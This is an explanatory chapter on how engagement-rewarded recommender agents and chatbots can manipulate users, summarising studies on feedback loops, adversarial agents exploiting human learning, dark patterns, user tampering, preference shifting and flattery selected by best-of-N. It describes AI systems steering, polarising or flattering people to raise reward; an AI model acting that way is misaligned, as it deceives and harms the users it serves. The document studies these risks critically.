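The model depends on the strong assumptions that users know roughly what a visit is worth to them and that the mix of content stays the same throughout a session. It also defines value as what users prefer on reflection, so an hour of idle scrolling that someone enjoyed only on impulse counts as a loss. Critics of paternalism would object to this definition.

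### Loops that settle and loops that grow

Moreishness is an example of feedback, in which the result of an action affects what happens next. In a *negative feedback loop*, the result reduces whatever started the process, as when a search engine answers a question and the user no longer needs to search. In a *positive feedback loop*, the result increases it, as when watching one video makes the viewer want another.

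If each video in a positive loop leads on average to g more, the loop produces 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g) videos in total, counting the first. The total is two when g is 0.5, ten when g is 0.9 and twenty when g is 0.95. Small improvements in an agent's choices therefore have the largest effect on users who already find it hard to stop.

An agent rewarded for engagement earns no further reward once a user no longer needs the service and leaves, so its training favours actions that delay the end of a session. Burr and colleagues describe game developers who monitor players' attention and adjust the game just before a player would lose interest and quit. They suggest the developers' likely purpose is to show players more of the features that cost money.

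The agent's own learning can close another loop, as in the news feed that shows readers more of whatever they click.

A positive feedback loop can be good for the user. In a good language course, each lesson makes the next one easier and more enjoyable. To judge a loop, we need to know whether the user is glad of where it leads, and engagement data don't show this.

Companies and their critics often disagree about whether platforms are designed to be addictive. In Euronews' *Is social media addictive by design and can you beat the algorithm* (2026), the researcher Schull says that social media companies would deny designing for addiction and say that they design to "optimise engagement". TikTok told the outlet that the European Commission's description of its platform as addictive was "categorically false" and pointed to its screen-time controls. Both sides could be right, since an agent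 can learn to encourage compulsive use even if nobody intended it to. The evidence on harm is still incomplete. The Joint Research Centre's *Addictive online design* (2026), a review for the European Commission, covers problematic use that "might result" from such design, along with research gaps and points of debate.

### Which headlines BBC readers click

In *What Makes Us Click?* (2012), Hensinger, Flaounas and Cristianini modelled which news stories readers click. They collected a year of stories from six news sites, including the BBC and The New York Times. Each site published a list of top stories, chosen by editors, and a list of its most clicked stories. The researchers paired top stories that made the most-clicked list with top stories from the same site and day that didn't.

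For each site, they trained a model to pick the more popular story in each pair, using only the words of the title and short description. The model gave each word a weight, added up the weights, and predicted that readers would click the story with the higher total. The models did better than chance, and six months later most still picked correctly more than 60% of the time.

Hensinger and colleagues then used the BBC model to score a year of top stories from 33 British and American outlets. Three tabloids, the Daily Mirror, the Daily Mail and The Sun, ranked highest, and the BBC ranked 25th.

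Burr and colleagues ask why BBC readers don't simply read the tabloids if they find tabloid-style stories so appealing. They suggest that these readers may be unable to resist such stories when they appear, even though they don't go looking for them. An agent trained on their clicks would then learn what they cannot resist.

The experiment is consistent with that explanation but doesn't test it, because no BBC reader chose between the BBC and the Mirror. Hensinger and colleagues warn that their data concern why people click on an article, not why they choose an outlet. A reader might go to the BBC for its accuracy and then open its liveliest story without any weakness of will. The model also treats all of a site's readers as one person and ignores pictures, which may have drawn some of the clicks.

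The scores also do not divide neatly into serious and trivial news. The Daily Telegraph, a broadsheet, came fourth and The Guardian seventh. Among the BBC's own stories, politics scored higher than entertainment. Across all six audiences, however, outlets that used more emotionally loaded adjectives tended to have more appealing stories, with a correlation of 0.68. A related study, *The Appeal of Politics on Online Readers* (Hensinger, Flaounas and Cristianini), found that public-affairs content reduced an article's appeal for 12 of the 14 audiences modelled.

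More recent work confirms that headlines predict clicks, though only modestly. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compares headlines on the BBC's most-read list with others from the same day. In the oldest data, the most-read page showed full headlines while the home page cut them short, so a model could have identified popular stories by length alone. Among headlines of similar length, the model scored the most-read headline higher about 60 to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result supports the prediction method, but the paper doesn't repeat the comparison with tabloids.

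Developers still use clicks to measure preference. *Preference-based learning for news headline recommendation* (2025) trains a recommender on 3,305 Facebook posts by the Canadian newspaper Le Soleil. The paper sorts the headlines into seven ranks by how many clicks each post received in a week, using boundaries agreed with the newspaper.

### Asking Twitter users what they wanted to see

The BBC study's only evidence of what readers wanted is their clicks. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked users directly in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed.

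Participants then saw both sets in a random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Because both sets were specific to the same person, differences between users couldn't explain the results. The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

Overall, users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with engagement ranking.

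A likely reason is that the political tweets in the engagement set expressed much more anger than those in the chronological set, by 0.75 standard deviations, and readers felt angrier after reading them. Across all topics, the engagement set was more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, and it left users with a worse opinion of that side. It also made them somewhat happier, which the researchers had predicted because companies test whether their rankings bring users back.

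Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets the user most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty they had rated. This feed contained less anger and less partisan content than Twitter's, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. What users say they want may therefore differ from what is good for public debate.

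The audit provides better evidence of a gap than the BBC study, but only over a short period. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they had to judge every tweet instead of scrolling past some. Long-term effects could be larger or smaller. If users learn to write what the algorithm promotes, angry tweets will become more common in the chronological feed too, and the comparison will understate the algorithm's effect. But in experiments on Facebook and Instagram that lasted up to three months, the ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political camps.

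### Exploiting predictable habits

Twitter's algorithm may have promoted anger only because it brought replies. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested what happens when an agent is trained specifically to steer people.

Training such an agent on live volunteers would take too long, so they first trained a neural network to predict how people behave in a simple task, using records of people who had done it normally. They then trained a reinforcement-learning agent, the *adversary*, against this simulated person. Finally, they tested the adversary on new volunteers.

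In one task, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and saw a smiley face when their choice earned a small reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall, but it could choose when to assign them. Its goal was to make people prefer one particular square, and they chose that square 70% of the time.

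The adversary hid the other square's rewards from the person. It first rewarded the target square often, until the person had settled on it. It then assigned rewards to the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it. If the person strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often to bring them back. These tactics relied on specific features of human learning. An adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm managed only 58% against the simulated person.

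In another task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it received no information about how each person was responding. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The last task was an investment game of ten rounds. In each round, a volunteer received 20 units of money and could send some to the adversary. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary rewarded for its own earnings returned generous amounts at first to win the volunteer's trust, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than one that repaid at random. When the researchers used the same method but rewarded the adversary for equal earnings, it used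 its influence to narrow the gap between the two players.

These were simple games for small sums, and the volunteers had no friends to consult and no rival product to turn to. In the first task, the agent also steered them between equally good options. The results show that an agent can find and use weaknesses in human learning, but not how much it could gain from them on a real website. *Attractor Inversion*, a later analysis of two such tasks, argues that the agent changes the overall pattern of people's decisions, including the preference they would drift towards if the rewards stopped, rather than tricking them one choice at a time. The paper also proposes an audit that could detect such steering from reward schedules.

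Evidence from real advertising is harder to interpret. In the 2017 studies by Matz and colleagues, advertisements matched to a person's personality drew more clicks and purchases than other advertisements. Burr and colleagues call this clear evidence that such techniques can control behaviour, though they add that most companies at the time used cruder methods.

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook had not randomly assigned users to the advertisements. Facebook's software picks the people within a target audience who seem most likely to respond, so the matched and mismatched advertisements may have reached different kinds of people. Matz and colleagues replied that this was highly unlikely to explain their results. Without random assignment, the size of the effect remains uncertain. Even a perfect experiment on clicks and purchases would not show whether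 the matched advertisements had exploited people or helped them find things they liked.

Experiments on *dark patterns*, designs that deceive users or push them into choices they would not otherwise make, use random assignment. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered American adults a data-protection plan of doubtful value. About 11% accepted when the choice was presented neutrally, 26% when it was presented with mild dark patterns, and 42% with aggressive ones, such as repeated screens that made refusing tedious. People with less education were more susceptible to the mild version.

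Everyone was offered the same plan, so the extra acceptances came from the design of the screens. An agent rewarded for sign-ups would pick the aggressive version. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that this version also made people angry, which could hurt a company later. The mild version more than doubled acceptances without a comparable backlash, so complaints would give a company little reason to drop it.

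### When engagement does track value

In many settings, engagement is a reasonable guide to what users want. Most people who click on a hotel are looking for a hotel, so the click is part of a trade that benefits both sides. The Twitter audit also found that users slightly preferred the engagement-ranked feed overall, despite the political tweets.

Kleinberg and colleagues show when a platform can safely rely on engagement. Suppose that no content has a moreishness above some small number α, and that the value of every item lies within β of a typical value v₀. If the best possible content has an average session length of T, then choosing the most engaging content costs the user at most:

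2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

If α and β are 0.01 and the other values stay as before (v₀ = 1.5, W = 1 and sessions of five items), the loss is at most about 0.12 out of a benefit of roughly 2.5. They compare such content to salad, which a host can keep refilling without harming guests. But a platform cannot confirm from engagement alone that its content is like this.

Companies also have commercial reasons to look beyond immediate engagement. For example, the Financial Times focuses on lifetime value, and Pinterest penalizes images that users quickly abandon. Aampe's agents greatly increased app opens but barely changed orders, so a company that tracked only opens would have misjudged how much it benefited. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to come back, so the number of returning users provides information that session length doesn't.

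How well this protects users depends on how much money a company makes from people who regret their choice. Suppose the news site earns £200 from each kept contract and £10 from each cancelled one. The timer brings in an average of £6.60 for every newcomer who sees it, and the plain offer £7.24, so the site earns less with the timer. But if subscribers take longer to cancel and pay £30 first, the timer brings in £7.80 and the plain offer £7.32. Once a cancelled contract brings in more than about £21, or 11% of the value of a kept one, an agent rewarded for revenue will choose the timer, even though two thirds of the people who sign up after seeing it still cancel.

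## Why an agent that plans ahead can gain by changing the user

The countdown timer exploited how newcomers already behaved. An agent that counts later rewards can also gain by shifting users' preferences, a second-order effect that Burr and colleagues treated as a side effect. If some kinds of user click more than others, the agent can get more clicks overall by turning users who click less into users who click more, even if it gets fewer clicks at first.

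### A calm user and an outrage item

Suppose a feed shows one item at a time and the agent earns a reward of 1 for each click. A calm user clicks calm items with probability 0.5 and outrage items with probability 0.3. Each outrage item the agent shows has a 0.2 chance of leaving the user permanently hooked. A hooked user clicks outrage items with probability 0.9 and still clicks calm items with probability 0.5.

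An agent that counts only the next click shows calm items. If it always shows them, its expected discounted total of clicks is 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + …, or 0.5/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.9, that is 5 clicks.

A user who is already hooked and sees only outrage is worth H = 0.9/(1 − γ), which is 9 clicks. A calm user who sees only outrage is worth some amount V. The first item brings 0.3 clicks on average. After it, the user is either hooked and worth H, or still calm and worth V again:

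V = 0.3 + γ(0.2H + 0.8V)

Solving for V gives:

V = (0.3 + 0.2γH)/(1 − 0.8γ)

With γ at 0.9, V is 1.92/0.28, or about 6.9 clicks, so the agent does better by showing outrage to a user who prefers calm items. With γ at 0.5, a hooked user is worth only 1.8 clicks, and V is 0.48/0.6 = 0.8. Always showing calm items is worth 1, so the agent does that instead.

| Discount factor | Always calm | Always outrage | User already hooked |
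|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.71 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 3.15 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 6.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 87 | 90 |

Showing one outrage item to a calm user loses 0.2 clicks now. With probability 0.2, it also adds 0.4 clicks to every later item, an expected gain of 0.2 × 0.4 × γ/(1 − γ). The switching point is where the gain equals the loss, which happens when 0.2(1 − γ) = 0.08γ, so γ is 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71.

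A more patient agent can gain from a weaker effect. With γ at 0.99, it would gain by showing outrage even if each item had only a 0.6% chance of hooking the user. But the effect has to last. If hooked users could recover, and γ were 0.9, the agent would no longer gain by showing outrage once the chance of recovery after each item exceeded about 29%. At that rate, a user stays hooked for three or four items on average.

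The agent can learn to hook users without any concept of being hooked, as long as its record of them, such as recent clicks, looks different for hooked and calm users. The learning rule for Q(s, a) then passes the high value of hooked users back to the outrage items that came before.

The calculation does not show that the user is worse off. The numbers would be the same if the content were opera instead of outrage and the agent were patiently teaching someone to love it.

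### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to look for such incentives before anyone trains an agent. The method uses a *causal influence diagram*, in which nodes represent the agent's decision, its reward and other relevant facts, and arrows run from causes to effects. In the paper's example of a content feed, one arrow runs directly from the posts shown to the user's clicks. A second path runs from the posts to the user's opinions, and from those opinions to the clicks.

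An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if its decision can change the expected reward by changing that variable. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. The user's influenced opinions lie on such a path. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but no arrow leads from the decision to them, so the agent cannot control them.

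A path in the diagram shows only that the agent could have an incentive to change the user, though a missing path rules one out. In the outrage example, the diagram is the same at every discount factor, but the agent tries to hook users only when the factor is above 0.71. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot compare the strength of incentives and that using it requires knowing the causal relationships. The method also leaves out side effects, such as an agent changing someone's opinions without having any incentive to do so.

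*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) applies these diagrams to recommenders that learn from clicks. In its example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The agent's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click an article on national politics next. A realistic diagram must therefore include interests that the agent cannot see, and an arrow from its recommendations to those interests.

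Kasirzadeh and Evans call it *user tampering* when a recommender influences these hidden interests to increase its reward. They distinguish two conditions:

- Tampering is *learnable* if the agent can change the user's interests and would earn more from the changed user.
- The agent *exploits* tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it in a world where recommendations didn't affect interests.

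In the outrage example, tampering is learnable at discount factors of both 0.5 and 0.9, because a hooked user is worth more than a calm one at either value. Only the agent with a discount factor of 0.9 tampers. If outrage items hooked nobody, that agent would show calm items.

The agent changes the person who clicks but not its reward function, which still gives 1 for a click. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most methods for stopping an agent from corrupting its own reward function therefore don't apply here.

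### Incentives that training hides or reveals

An agent that could gain from changing its users may still never learn to do so. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study when agents do learn it. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is their term for an algorithm changing the data it will later receive. For example, a recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks could score higher by improving its predictions or by making its users easier to predict. It might change their interests or drive away the people whose clicks are hard to guess.

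An incentive is *hidden* if the learner never responds to it, however long the learner trains. Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests to find out which training methods keep an incentive hidden.

In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. The discount factor is 0, so the agent should ignore the next round and defect. When trained with an ordinary policy-gradient method, it almost always did.

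They then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of an agent at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents that happened to cooperate got higher rewards in later rounds, so the training kept and copied them. Large populations often learned to cooperate, even though each agent's reward and discount factor had not changed.

The other test used supervised prediction. The learner predicted two random numbers that both averaged zero, so its best prediction for each was zero. But predicting above 0.5 for one number made the other less variable, and so easier to predict, in the next round. Ordinary training passed this test too, and population-based training again often failed.

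Cooperation is harmless in these tests, but it stands for any action that gives up reward now to create a more profitable situation later. A company does something similar to population-based training when it runs several versions of a recommender for weeks and keeps the one whose users return most. Even if each version is trained only on immediate clicks, this selection favours any behaviour that brings users back, including changing what they want.

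A Q-learning agent with a discount factor of 0 failed even without this outer layer of selection, continuing to cooperate 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It explored in only 10% of rounds, so it usually repeated its last choice. When it cooperated, it was therefore usually also receiving the benefit of having cooperated in the previous round, and it mistakenly credited that benefit to its current choice.

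### Why a short horizon is only a partial safeguard

In the outrage example, lowering the discount factor to 0.5 removes the incentive. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why this doesn't work in general.

Part of their analysis supports short horizons. An agent trained to look only five steps ahead cannot learn a plan that takes ten, and it may not have time to make up the reward it loses while changing the user. They also consider a user with two possible states, whom the agent can move permanently and with certainty from the first to the second. They prove that an agent that looks far enough ahead will always make this move if the best average reward after it is higher than the best average without it. The outrage example involves chance, but the same logic applies because a hooked user brings 0.9 clicks per item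 and a calm one 0.5.

But an agent with a short horizon can also miss the later drawbacks of influencing users. Clickbait gets a click now but makes the user trust the site less later. An agent that counts only the next click keeps choosing clickbait, while one that looks further ahead learns to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. In the countdown timer example, too, the agent would have needed to look six months ahead to learn that most of its new subscribers cancelled.

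A short-sighted agent has no incentive to change users, because it counts only the next click, but it can also change them by accident. Suppose a bandit algorithm runs the calm-and-outrage feed and picks an item at random 10% of the time. While its estimates favor calm items, 5% of the items it shows are outrage, and each item shown has a 1% chance of hooking a calm user. After 41 items per user, about a third of users are hooked, and outrage gets more clicks on average than calm. If the bandit relies on recent results and cannot tell hooked users from calm ones, it will switch to showing everyone outrage.

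### Simulated users

Researchers have mostly studied these incentives with simulated users, because experiments on real people would raise ethical problems and people's preferences cannot be observed directly.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a news feed that shows each user 30 items, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They trained a Q-learning agent on five simulated users. The "strong left" user, for example, initially clicked left-wing items with probability 0.4 and other items with probability 0.1. Each time a partisan user saw an item from the opposing side, that user became more likely to click items from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. The researchers based this rule on a 2018 field study by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

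With left-wing users, the agent learned a strategy in three stages:

1. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing items, which revealed the user's leaning.
2. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing items, which the user rarely clicked.
3. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing items to a user who was now more likely to click them.

It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed the centrist user, whom it could not polarise, only centrist items. It used the same strategy on users who were not part of its training.

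However, Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a crude policy earned similar rewards to the agent's strategy. The crude policy recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had drawn the most clicks per item. They find this concerning because the agent kept learning to polarise users even though a safer policy was almost as good. It also means that a designer in this setting could avoid the behaviour while giving up little reward.

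The change harmed users more in a simulation from *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). The simulation represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle. Most users started near 130 degrees, but users with tastes in certain other directions chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The paper compared an agent trained by reinforcement learning on long-term engagement with a short-sighted one.

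The long-term agent moved most users to one region of the circle and got a total engagement of 7.49, compared with 5.71 for the short-sighted agent. The researchers then scored the items users had chosen by the tastes those users had started with. The long-term agent scored −0.08 and the short-sighted agent 1.99, so people with the original tastes would have got nothing out of what the long-term agent led users to choose. The short-sighted agent shifted tastes in the same direction, but much less.

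Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article visited less often. These changes were built into the simulation, so the researchers tested whether population-based training would add to them. The training made predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, which suggests that weak learners couldn't learn to gain by changing what users liked or who visited.

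Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use mathematics to show that an agent may not need a plan at all. They represent a user's preferences and each item as arrows of length 1, p and q. The user's liking for an item is p·q, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. After each recommendation, the preferences change by this rule:

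p ← p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1

The number η sets how fast the user's preferences change. Each time the site shows an item, the preferences move towards it if the user likes it and away from it if the user dislikes it. If η is 0.1 and the site keeps showing an item that the user likes moderately, at 0.5, the liking rises to 0.83 after ten showings and 0.97 after twenty.

In this model, a recommender can maximise liking by finding any item that the user likes slightly and repeating it. Its regret never exceeds a fixed amount, however long it runs. High ratings therefore don't show that the recommender found what the user wanted, since the user may have come to want what it offered. If many users are shown the same few items, their tastes collapse towards those items, which Dean and Morgenstern call *mode collapse*. Always showing a user the closest available match still shifts their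 tastes unless the match is exact.

These studies show that common algorithms can find and use a way of changing people if one exists. They don't show that real people change in these ways, because the researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated users change. The rules also contradict each other. In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, showing left-wing users a right-wing article would increase their interest in right-wing articles, but under the other two rules it would push them further left. An agent would learn opposite strategies, and at most one of them could work on a given person.

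The simulations also leave out much of what makes real users hard to steer. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people get bored with very similar recommendations, which would make repetition less effective. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a reinforcement-learning agent would act on its incentive to change users, and that not every real setting will be like this. Sparr, who simulated agents deliberately rewarded for changing political beliefs, says his thesis isn't meant to prove that such tampering is happening now.

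### Whose preferences should count

If an agent can change what people want, satisfying their wants is no longer a clear goal. Carroll et al. (2024) give the example of Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob now rates being shown this content at −100, but he would rate it at +100 once he believed in the conspiracies. If an agent shows him the content and adds up his ratings as he gives them, it loses 100 at the first step, breaks even at the second and is ahead from the third.

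The original Bob would want the agent never to show him such content, even if he later came to believe it. The converted Bob would want the agent always to show it, even if he later stopped believing, so no policy is best for both. To model this, Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function of standard reinforcement learning with one for each state of mind the person could be in. The designer then has to decide which of these reward functions the agent should optimize.

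They compare eight possible answers and find a problem with each.

| What the agent maximises | Problem |
|---|---|
| The user's ratings at each moment | It can pay to make the user easier to please. Recommenders trained on long-term engagement come closest to this. |
| The final user's rating of everything that happened | The agent may do anything to the user who exists now, provided the later one approves. |
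| The initial user's ratings throughout | The agent resists later changes of mind, and can still push the user into an unhappy state. |
| Ratings by the user as they would have become without the agent | The agent cannot help the user improve on that path, and may still influence them in unwanted ways. |
| The user's ratings at each moment, without altering how their preferences develop | Often the agent can do nothing at all. |
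| Only the next rating | The agent may still choose clickbait, and it loses the benefits of planning. |
| Ratings under one set of preferences the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose that set, and the agent may still lead the user away from it. |
| Only improvements that every possible version of the user would accept over having no agent | Often no such improvement exists. |

Even under the third answer, which looks safest, an agent that always serves the original user can gain by changing them. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will hate being one. If the assistant serves the original Derek, it will make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he becomes.

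Mathematics alone cannot settle which version of a person to trust. Most people would side with the original Bob. But if the agent offers piano practice to someone who dislikes it now and will love it later, the ratings could be exactly the same as Bob's, and many people would side with the later self. Ashton and Franklin give a related example. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, so a recommender that changed his taste would be doing him a favour. They propose judging changes by what people want to want, but acknowledge that a recommender might learn to change that too.

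Carroll and colleagues' examples prove that each answer can fail, but not that it often will. The examples also assume that the designer knows exactly what each version of the person wants and how the agent's actions affect them, so better data wouldn't remove the problem. People manage to help friends with changing wishes even without a complete theory of how to do it, and Carroll and colleagues conclude that an agent might also strike an acceptable balance.

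### Do feeds change people's attitudes?

The incentive matters in practice only if ranking changes people, the change lasts, and the changed users bring in more reward. Field experiments have mainly tested whether ranking changes people, usually by measuring political attitudes.

Over short periods, what people see affects how they feel. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, users thought worse of the other political side right after reading tweets chosen by the engagement ranking. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested a longer exposure in an experiment published in *Science* in 2025. For ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, a browser extension reordered the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers, moving posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party either up or down.

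People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, by about two points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. The experiment shows that ranking can change feelings within days, but not how long the change lasts. It also doesn't show what X's own algorithm does, because the researchers chose which posts to move.

The experiments that Andrew Guess and colleagues ran on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election lasted longer, at three months. They randomly assigned more than 20,000 users of each platform to either a chronological feed or the usual algorithmic one. Users with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw different content, but their political attitudes didn't differ significantly from those of the other users.

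A more recent experiment suggests one reason why. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more engaged and moved towards more conservative positions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect.

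This asymmetry matters for interpreting the Facebook and Instagram results. Most of those users had been seeing algorithmically ranked feeds for years. If the ranking had already changed their views, and the change lasted, then turning it off for three months might make no difference. *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* (Springer Nature, 2026) points out that the earlier experiments couldn't rule this out. But those experiments don't support it either, and a result from X in 2023 may not apply to platforms with different rankings and users.

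The experiments agree on some measures. Turning X's algorithm on or off had no significant effect on hostility between the parties or on which party people said they belonged to, although the algorithm did change their views on particular issues.

Part of the lasting effect on X may come from changes in whom users follow, as well as changes in what they think. According to Nature Asia, an analysis of the feeds showed that the algorithm promoted conservative and activist posts and demoted traditional news outlets. Users with the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appear in a chronological feed after the algorithm is turned off. For an agent that plans ahead, changing whom a user follows would be as useful as changing the user's mind, because either one affects what the user clicks later.

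In the X experiment, engagement and conservative views both increased, but this doesn't show that the algorithm had learned to shift opinions in order to raise engagement. The posts may have drawn more clicks and changed some minds as a side effect. None of these experiments tested the incentive itself, which would require assigning similar users to agents with short or long planning horizons, tracking what the users want, and checking whether those who change bring in more reward.

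Evidence about what people see cannot confirm that their preferences have changed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, find mixed results on whether recommenders narrow the range of views in people's feeds, with some systems preserving diversity. They also stress that what a system shows is different from what a user prefers.

The long-term effects remain untested. The longest of these experiments lasted three months, while many people use the same feed for years. None followed people from their first day on a platform, when a lasting change might be easiest to detect. They also changed individuals' feeds while everyone else's stayed the same, so they couldn't measure what happens when ranking changes what a person's friends believe and post.

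## Chatbots trained on users' reactions

A chatbot writes its own messages, whereas a feed can promote only what somebody has posted, and the news site's agent could show only the two offers that staff had written. The chatbot runs on a *large language model*, a program that produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time by giving every possible next token a probability and drawing one. The conversation so far is the state, the reply is the action, and the model is the policy.

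### From a menu to free text

The countdown-timer agent kept a record of how each of its offers performed, but a chatbot has too many possible replies to do the same. Even if only ten tokens were plausible at each step, a fifty-token reply could take 10⁵⁰ forms. Developers can instead train a second model to predict how users will react to replies that no user has seen yet.

When an agent chooses from a menu, staff can also check every action in advance. The news site's agent could mislead visitors only if someone had written a misleading clock. A chatbot can produce a false claim, a compliment or a plea to stay that nobody at the company has read. If users react well to such text, training makes similar text more likely. Meta's ad-writing model had some of this freedom, but advertisers saw each ad before it ran.

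The state holds more information about the user too, because people ask chatbots for advice on personal matters in their own words, which may show how easily they can be swayed. The chatbot can also answer objections as they come up. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that a conversation with OpenAI's model GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model. For the larger GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52%.

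### From reactions to replies

Developers first train a model to predict text, using a very large collection of writing. They then fine-tune it on examples of good replies. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it updates ChatGPT this way.

Developers can use users' reactions to score a chatbot's replies, as Meta used clicks to score the text from its ad-writing model. They record what the user did after each reply, such as giving a thumbs-up, sending another message, buying something or changing a survey answer, and train a reward model to predict it. The reward model then scores new replies, and the developers use those scores either to choose among the replies or to retrain the chatbot.

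The usual way to select a reply is called *best-of-N*. The chatbot writes N replies to the same message, and the user sees only the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's replies flatter the user, and the reward model scores flattery above everything else. If N is 4, the chance that at least one reply is flattering is 1 − 0.95⁴, so the user sees flattery about 19% of the time. If N is 16, the user sees it about 56% of the time.

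Selection leaves the chatbot unchanged and can make a kind of reply at most N times as common. Retraining has no such limit. If the developer trains the chatbot to imitate the replies selected from four candidates, and it does so perfectly, 19% of its replies will be flattering even without further selection. A second round raises the share to 56% and a third to 96%. This can happen without anyone asking for flattery, as long as users' ratings favour it.

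### Replies chosen to keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that play friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used best-of-N to make these characters more engaging. The chatbot was GPT-J, a small open model. The team had fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary dialogue made it dull.

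The team labelled replies based on users' behaviour. One label marked a reply as good if the user kept sending messages, and another if the user didn't press the button that asks for a different reply. Reward models trained on millions of these labels then picked the best of four candidate replies.

In a 30-day test, the team randomly assigned new users to a chatbot with one of three reward models or to the same chatbot without one. The table shows how each version with a reward model differed from the one without.

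| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Training on the label based on longer conversations increased conversation length the most but did the least to bring users back. This fits the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which session length is a poor guide to whether a visit was worthwhile and the user's decision to return is a better one. In other tests, the team made conversations up to 70% longer.

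These results come from randomised tests on real users, so they show that the method keeps people talking and coming back, but not whether the users were better or worse off. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk longer when they enjoy the conversation, but didn't measure anything that could have contradicted this, such as sleep, loneliness or regret.

### When only a few users can be swayed

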